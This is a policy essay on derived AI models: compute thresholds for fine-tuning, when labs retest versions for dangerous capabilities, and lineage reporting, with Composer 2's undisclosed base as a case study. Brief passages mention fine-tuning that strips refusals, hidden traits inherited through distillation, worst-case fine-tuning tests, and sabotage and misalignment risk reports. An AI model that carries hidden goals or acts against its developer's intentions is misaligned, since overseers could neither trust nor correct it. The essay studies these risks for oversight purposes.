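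Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but revise them. For a US executive order then in force, they recommended counting fine-tuning towards a model's total compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on an estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute raises performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. Their 15% threshold is less than half of the EU's one third, but it determines when extra training counts towards a model's total, while the Commission's threshold determines when a new company takes on duties.

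They also recommended adjusting the count for distilled and enlarged models to reflect the training those methods save. That would address the R1 example better than a lower percentage would. However, they warned that they estimated the savings from experiments designed for other purposes. If a regulator used these estimates in place of a number that developers can calculate, developers could easily dispute the result.

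The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defends it because developers can estimate it fairly easily, which matters when thousands of small companies have to check whether the rules apply to them. The AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to replace compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that fine-tuning usually doesn't greatly increase a model's general abilities, which supports leaving most modifiers alone.

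Another reply is that a small modification could still be significant under the guidelines, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. But the European Commission tells companies in its published answers to common questions that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third. A company that relied on this could reasonably object if the Commission later held it responsible for a modification that used half a percent of the original model's training compute.

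The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. That helps when a small model turns out to be unusually capable. It may help less when a company makes somebody else's model dangerous with a small modification, because designation places duties on the model's provider, and the company that modified it might not count as a provider.

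## When do developers test a derived model again?

A developer has to decide which releases to test for dangerous capabilities, even when European Union law treats a dozen of them as one model. These tests measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, and whether it could automate AI research.

Testing every release gives direct evidence about each one, but thorough testing is slow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, allowed about a month for a full assessment and the decision that followed.

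Developers can instead rely on the parent's results. If Alder is far from being able to help with a biological weapon, and Alder-Math was only trained further in algebra, new biology tests would probably find no dangerous ability. But training in mathematics may also improve a model's programming, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A distilled student may have picked up hidden traits from its teacher. Developers therefore set conditions, called triggers, under which a new version needs its own assessment.

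### Current triggers

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The company may exempt low-risk releases, such as a trial by a few trusted testers. It counts a later version as the same model if its basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, much as the European Commission does.

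After further training, the company compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using general benchmarks and facts such as size and origin. The new version needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs significantly better, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge the second condition, it may run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. For example, much better poetry would not require a new assessment, but a small improvement in virology might if the previous version was already close to a danger threshold.

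These rules are harder to apply to distilled models because a student that starts from random weights could count either as a version of its teacher or as a new model, as under the EU guidelines. Many students are also too weak to be frontier models. Google DeepMind may run its quick comparison on weaker models, but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic now times its risk analyses by schedule as well as by capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of the company's publicly available models. Between reports, a new public model needs its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A model used only inside the company needs one if its risks significantly exceed those of the models already analysed, and Anthropic then has 30 days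 to publish it. These are minimum requirements for publishing risk analyses, and Anthropic may run tests more often.

Anthropic has no separate rule for fine-tuned or distilled versions, but expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. A small model distilled from a larger one would usually be weaker than the original, so it would rarely need an analysis between Risk Reports. The next report would still have to cover it if it was public.

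OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly significant gains in capability. They also include significant changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. A model can therefore need a new assessment even if its weights haven't changed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

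### Fixed numbers that developers dropped

Earlier frameworks relied more on fixed numbers. Several used effective compute, which expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high, even if the improvement came from better methods.

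OpenAI (2023) planned to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Until February 2026, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for Anthropic's policy decided otherwise.

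Anthropic counted months because it had no good way to measure how much these improvements added. The count was crude, since a company can do a lot of fine-tuning in six months or almost none. A single round of fine-tuning can add a lot of ability, as it did for the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, and a calendar rule alone would not have required anyone to test those models until months later.

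The interval was three months until October 2024. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Some of its tests that year had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. Weak tests can miss a model's abilities, so testing less often but more carefully was probably a reasonable trade.

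None of the three companies' later frameworks uses a fixed multiple of compute. This avoids false precision but makes the rules harder to enforce. An outsider can tell that six months have passed, but can't easily dispute a company's judgement that an improvement was not "material". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, makes the related criticism that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

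### How small updates add up

A trigger also needs a starting point from which to measure gains. Suppose Alder scores 50 on a test of some dangerous ability, and its developer has assessed it fully. The developer will repeat the full assessment on a later version if a quick test shows a gain of more than 5 points. The developer then releases five updates that each add 3 points.

| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last version fully assessed |
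| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Update 2 | 56 | 3 | 6, so the developer assesses it |
| Update 3 | 59 | 3 | 3 |
| Update 4 | 62 | 3 | 6, so the developer assesses it |
| Update 5 | 65 | 3 | 3 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never conducts another full assessment, even though the fifth update is 15 points above the only version it assessed. If it compares each update with the last version it assessed, it assesses the second and fourth updates, and no unassessed release is more than 3 points above the last version assessed.

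If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, five updates multiply it by about 7.6, although no single update comes close to a fourfold increase. If the developer measures from the last assessed model, the fourth update would exceed the fourfold limit, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

Comparing with the last assessed version also helps when the quick test is noisy. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8. The second update's true gain of 6 points would then measure below 5 about 36% of the time. If the developer missed that gain, the third update would be 9 points above the last assessed version, and its gain would measure below 5 only about 8% of the time.

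The frameworks use different starting points.

| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | last model fully assessed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | three to six months, or a significant gain in between | all models with a public risk analysis |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | last version fully assessed |
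| OpenAI, 2025 | a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | capability thresholds and existing reports |

Google DeepMind's rule, like Anthropic's old one, prevents the drift in the example. It is less clear whether Anthropic's current rule does, because its public analyses include system cards, the documents companies publish about a model when they release it. If each of Alder's updates had a system card that analysed the relevant risks, each update would raise the starting point for the next. That would be harmless if every card included new test results, but if a card mainly repeated the parent's results, the starting point would rise without new evidence. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they have to cover every public model.

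The right size for a trigger also depends on how close the assessed version was to a dangerous level. If that level is 52 in the example, the first update takes the model past it without triggering a new assessment. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds somewhat below its danger thresholds to catch models that might reach a dangerous level before their next assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy let the responsible officer restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

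### When a relative's assessment is enough

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets explicit conditions for relying on a related model. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The July 2025 version lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged separately for each systemic risk.

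The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared or have gone through the full process of assessing and reducing risks. The company must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet further conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, although the company can disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the models, including in their tools and safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

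A company whose model qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report on the model every six months. It still has to assess the model's risks itself.

The comparison is separate for each risk, so Alder-Math might qualify for biological risks but not for cyberattacks if its training also improved its programming. Alder-Think would be a harder case, because it could score no higher than Alder on any benchmark and still have a hidden fault from Birch.

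The code's starting point also makes it fairly hard for small gains to add up without review. A developer that kept Alder as the reference model would have to justify the fifth update's full 15-point gain over Alder, not just the last 3 points. To make a later update the new reference, the developer would first have to put that update through the full process.

### Evidence from earlier models in practice

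Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, shows how the old triggers worked. Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition for a full assessment when compared with Claude Opus 4. It still reran some of the tests, so it had direct evidence about the new model as well as its predecessor's results.

In another case, comparison with an earlier model led to an additional report. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5 in capability. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. As a series of models approaches a threshold, an older model's results become less reassuring because a smaller improvement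 would cross it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence from earlier models with evidence about newer ones. It argues, based partly on experience with Anthropic's previous models, that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The argument also rests on how Anthropic trained the covered models and what its own alignment assessment found. The misalignment analysis has a short separate section on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2.

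Experience with previous models is useful evidence about new ones if the company trained them in similar ways. That evidence would be much weaker after a change in training methods, even if the new model's test scores were almost the same. A capability test can show that a student model is less capable than its teacher, but it can't show that the student has the same intentions.

Developers face a similar question within a single training run. Google DeepMind assesses various checkpoints, both before and after release. If a company fully tests a checkpoint and then trains it for two more weeks before release, the results strictly apply to an earlier version of the released model. A few quick tests on both sets of weights would show whether their abilities differ.

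### Testing a base model by what it could become

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't assess every version that other people will make, so it has to estimate before release how dangerous any of them could become. Safety training offers limited protection, because anyone with the weights can try to remove it.

Anthropic applied some of this reasoning to its closed models in 2025. Its full assessments had to include versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning, expert prompts and additional software. The company left some margin in case someone stole a model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service in the following months, though it acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It also thought a model needing its stronger safeguards might be unable to pass the required safety tests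 if its weights were public, since fine-tuning could probably remove those safeguards easily.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how capable fine-tuned versions of the model could become in dangerous fields. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models, and did not substantially advance what open models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

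Testing a copy that has been trained further gives much better evidence than testing the original model alone, but it can't establish the worst case. In Qu's experiments, the same reinforcement learning did nothing for one copy of a small Qwen model but greatly improved another that had first trained on 100 suitable examples. A tester who tried reinforcement learning alone would have badly underestimated the model. Someone may also find a better training method after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

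Comparing a model with others that are already public can also bring back the problem of drift. Suppose five developers release open models in turn, each 3 points more capable than the best one before it. Each can truthfully argue that its release adds little risk, but together they raise publicly available ability by 15 points. Google DeepMind allows this kind of comparison when deciding whether a release is acceptable. Anthropic allows it too, but promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and requires its board's approval when the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

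## What should a report on a derived model say?

A developer can reuse a parent model's safety results only if it knows which weights were tested and what has changed since. Buyers and researchers need the same facts to tell how much of a derived model's score comes from its parent, and they usually have to rely on what the developer publishes. Several kinds of document have a place for a model's ancestry, but most record little more than the parent's name, and developers often omit even that.

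### Model cards and the parent field

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document covering a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. It has become the most widely adopted format for reporting on models, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

On Hugging Face, a model's card is a text file that begins with labelled fields. One field, base_model, holds the parent's repository name, or a list of names for a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site then infers whether the model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, unless the uploader specifies the type.

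These options suit Alder-Math and Alder-Blend, but not Alder-Think. There is no relation type for distillation, and Birch has no repository to name because its developer offers it only as an online service. The university group could list its collection of Birch's answers in a separate field for datasets, but a reader would have to open the dataset's page to find out that the answers came from Birch.

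The weights in a repository can also change while its name stays the same. If Alder's developer replaced the files, Alder-Math's page would still point to "Alder". The group could identify the weights it used by recording a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if any weight changes.

Another field, new_version, links an old model to the product that replaces it. The replacement may not be derived from the old model's weights. A developer might train Alder-Math 2 from Birch and still present it as the new version of Alder-Math.

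### How often developers fill the fields in

Model cards have become more common. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 40% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face had a card. Two years later, Laufer and colleagues found that 67% had one, although they used a different sample. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* encourages uploaders to write a card but doesn't require it.

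Fewer than 30% of models name a parent, though many more have a card. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used Llama 3 to read the cards of more than 500,000 models. Including models without cards, the researchers concluded that about 60% of some 800,000 models had no useful information about their ancestry. They then checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. The others often named only the original base model. By this estimate, at most about a fifth of all the models had a card that named the right parent.

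A report should name the model's immediate parent rather than a more distant ancestor. If someone fine-tunes Alder-Chat but lists Alder as the parent, the new model's apparent gain includes everything Alder-Chat's developer added. A fault that began in Alder-Chat would also be harder to trace.

Some of the missing entries are easy to recover. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 derived models whose parents were known. The program ignored the labelled fields and listed the model names in the card's ordinary text. It found the right parent for 54% of the models, almost always as the first name on its list. A hosting site could therefore suggest a parent and ask the uploader to confirm it. For the other 46%, the parent's name didn't appear in the text in a form the program could find.

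None of these studies measured how often an uploader deliberately names a false parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that uploaders enter much of this information by hand, and that it is often missing or inconsistent. To get reliable derivations for heavily downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour.

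Data parents are becoming harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Bills of materials

Software companies use a bill of materials to list the components in a program, so that they can find every affected product when one component has a fault. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for AI models. CycloneDX has an optional pedigree entry for listing the components that another component came from. In SPDX, a developer can record descent as a relationship between two entries.

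This could be useful for derived models. If somebody found a hidden bias in Alder, a company with complete records could search them for every product that uses Alder-Math, Alder-Chat or Alder-Blend. But a format can't supply information that the developer never recorded.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much information is available about 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It used an existing tool to turn each model's public information into a CycloneDX record. The tool scores five categories of fields by multiplying the share of fields present by the category's weight, then subtracts a penalty if important fields are missing.

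The records scored 54 out of 100 on average. Every record earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format version and the record's serial number, which describe the record more than the model. The average record had less than a fifth of the fields for model-card information, a category worth 30 points. About 73% of the records gave a licence, and 39% listed training datasets.

None of the five categories specifically covers ancestry, so a model could score well without a named parent. The score also measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. A company that required suppliers to reach a minimum score might get fuller records without learning where its models came from.

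### Licences that require a name

A base model's developer can also require attribution as a condition of use. A user's post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, quotes such a clause from the licence for Kimi K2.5. Under the clause, commercial products and services with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" in their user interface, even if they use a derived model.

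VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met this requirement when it launched Composer 2 without naming its base model. Moonshot said the partnership was authorised but didn't mention the clause in the statement Willison reproduced, so it is unclear whether the clause applied to that arrangement.

Under the clause, users would learn which model a large product came from, but not which version or how much the later developer had changed. The clause also does not cover smaller products, which include most of the derived models on Hugging Face.

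Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who uses Llama to create or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs as well as those built from its weights. It wouldn't work if every developer adopted it, because a model with two parents couldn't start with both names. Listing the parents in a standard field would avoid this problem.

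### Reports on test results

Besides a model's ancestry, a report should include test results so that readers can judge what the later training added. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has the clearest rule for reporting which weights a developer tested.

Under this rule, a developer must list the versions it used in each test and state whether any was identical to the released model. If it tested only an earlier or alternative version, it must also estimate how the released model's capabilities differ to get full credit. In the standard's invented example, a developer labels each version with the date and time it was saved. A hash would be better because an evaluator with access to the weights could check it.

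STREAM doesn't require the parent's score. It recommends a comparison with human experts but allows another reference, such as a stronger model, when that isn't possible. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with other models can hide a dangerous absolute level of ability, the same drift that affects comparisons with earlier releases. A report should therefore include an absolute standard alongside the parent's score. Outsiders can grade a report against STREAM, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with it.

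Government bodies have also begun to publish guidance on ordinary benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the EU and Japan, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

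The Network advises evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but not always to use the same prompts. Identical prompts are right for testing how a particular prompt works, but to find out what each model can do, evaluators may need to find a suitable prompt for each one.

Prompt format can greatly change a derived model's measured lead over the original. Alder-Math's lead over Alder shrank from 15 points to 3 when Alder got a plain prompt instead of a chat template. The most informative report would give both figures, since the 15-point lead matters to someone who has to use the template and the 3-point lead is closer to what the training added.

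*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for test results and a public database of more than 200,000 of them. A record includes the model's name, the settings, the scores, who ran the test, and whether it was the developer's own or independent. The paper gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which had reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. Different harnesses caused this 14.9-point difference, which is larger than Composer 2's same-harness gain on either public test.

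A shared database could make it easier to find a parent's score. If someone has already run Alder in a standard harness, Alder-Math's developer can use that harness and cite the existing result. But both records must refer to the right weights, and the record format identifies models by developer and name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reproduces many of that format's fields, lists the model's name as required and the version of the software running the model as optional. An automatic check can confirm that a record has the required fields and a valid form, but not that its contents are true.

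### A record for Composer 2

Composer 2 shows what these practices leave out, because Cursor disclosed much more about the model after launch than at launch. The table draws on Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2*, its technical report and its later public statements.

| Field | At launch | Added later | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base and version | not named | Kimi K2.5, the openly released checkpoint | exact revision of the files |
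| Training steps | continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning | three phases of continued pretraining, ending with a short fine-tuning on coding tasks | amount of data in each phase |
| Compute share | none | about a quarter from the base | what the quarter counts |
| Teachers | none | the model itself, for some added layers | source of the fine-tuning examples and whether there was an outside teacher |
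| Exact checkpoint | product name | internal identifier, found by an outsider | whether those weights produced the published scores |
| Harness | official framework and default settings for Terminal-Bench, average of five runs | Cursor's own harness for its models, with extra instructions for the public tests | exact version of the harness |
| Base's score in the same harness | none | 36.0 on CursorBench, 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 47.3 on Terminal-Bench | Composer 2's score in Moonshot's harness |
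| Contamination checks | none | CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor's private work | results of any checks for the two public tests |

In its launch post, Cursor credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base". A reader who didn't know about Kimi K2.5 would naturally have credited Cursor with the whole base. A later version of the post mentions the technical report, which names Kimi K2.5, but the post itself still doesn't name it.

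At launch, Cursor published a comparison of Composer 2 with its own earlier models. Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher than the previous product, Composer 1.5, on CursorBench, 7.8 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 higher on Terminal-Bench. But according to the report, Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, so the launch comparison combined the effects of a new base and new training.

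The proper comparison, between Composer 2 and its base model Kimi K2.5 in the same harness, would have made Cursor's training look better, because the gains measured that way were larger on all three tests. A developer that hides its base model can't publish this evidence without revealing which model it used.

The best evidence about the checkpoint is the identifier that an outside developer intercepted. VentureBeat quotes it as ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The 0317 probably refers to March 17, two days before the launch, and s515 may refer to a training step. Cursor didn't publish the weights, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the model it tested.

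A good form would also distinguish "none" from "not stated" in the entry for outside teachers. Cursor trained some extra layers, which help the model produce text faster, to match the main model's own predictions. This is distillation, but it doesn't bring in ability from another developer. Cursor doesn't say in the report who or what wrote the examples for the short fine-tuning phase, so an empty entry for outside teachers means "not stated" here.

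Cursor argues that CursorBench completely avoids contamination because its tasks come from the company's own coding sessions. That is a good reason to think Kimi K2.5 had not seen the tasks, but Composer 2 could have seen them unless Cursor kept those sessions out of its own training data. The report warns that public coding tests often leak into training data, but it doesn't describe checking either model for contamination on the two public tests it uses.

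### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to keep a base model secret. VentureBeat suggests two for Cursor: its valuation depended partly on being seen as an AI research company, and some American customers are wary of Chinese models. But that wariness is also a reason to tell customers which base was used, since they can't act on a concern about a model's origin if they don't know the origin.

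Knowing the name of a base model does little to help competitors copy the later training. Cursor's technical report disclosed far more, including its training methods and how it chose Kimi K2.5 over other bases. Cursor's announcement of the next version, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, also named the base. A general trade-secret exemption for the parent model's name and version therefore seems hard to justify.

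Developers have a stronger case for keeping secret the training data, the amount used in each phase and the details of dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive test details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The same arrangement could cover a model's ancestry. An evaluator might confirm that the released weights were the ones tested, and list any outside models whose outputs the developer had used, without publishing the data.

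South Korea's expert panel did something similar when it inspected its teams' training logs. The public has to trust such a panel, which sees only what the developer gives it. But lying to an inspector would be riskier for a developer than leaving a field blank.

### The burden on small developers

A hobbyist who uploads a quantized copy can't be expected to write a technical report, but can name the parent model in one line. Most of the work of reporting comes from long descriptions and repeated tests. Many developers already keep their model cards short. Laufer and colleagues found a median length of 238 words.

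Software can fill in part of the report. Many programs for training models already add information to the model card when they upload the result. Such a program has to load the parent's weights, so it could record their exact version automatically.

Writing a whole card automatically is less reliable. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), 54% of the generated cards were completely correct, and the median card among the rest had an error in only one section. Most of the incorrect information didn't match the card's cited source. The tool also tended to fill gaps with plausible but unverifiable details. A blank parent-model field is better than an invented parent because readers can see that the information is missing.

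Testing the parent can double the number of runs, so it would be reasonable to require this only when a developer advertises an improvement over other models or relies on the parent's safety results. For quantized copies, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* already recommends that uploaders link to the original and document any difference in performance. A small developer who can't afford a full test could run both models on the same random sample of questions and report the uncertainty.

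### False declarations

A compulsory parent field could also give developers a reason to lie if buyers or regulators penalised certain parents. Developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard removed the merge tag when the tag hid their models. Asking for ancestry without penalising honest answers would reduce the incentive to lie but wouldn't remove it.

Comparing weights can expose some false claims about which model a derived model's weights came from, but it cannot reveal a hidden teacher model. For a closed model, an evaluator would need confidential access to the weights to make that comparison.

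Another approach is to create the record during training instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record of the datasets, software and model files as a model trains. AICert goes further by using secure hardware to tie the training settings and hashes of the data to the resulting model. This would make it hard for a developer to replace one parent model with another in the record after training.

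These tools can't settle every question about data. A hash can prove that the university group trained Alder-Think on a particular file, but not that Birch wrote the answers in it. The group would still have to declare that, or an inspector would have to learn it from the group's requests to Birch.

A report should also keep a permanent record of mistakes and late disclosures. Batzner and colleagues don't let anyone edit an accepted record in their database, so contributors have to publish a separate correction or retraction. If lineage records worked this way, Composer 2's original entry would still list its base model as unnamed, and a dated correction would identify it as Kimi K2.5. Anyone who had relied on the first version could see what had changed and when.
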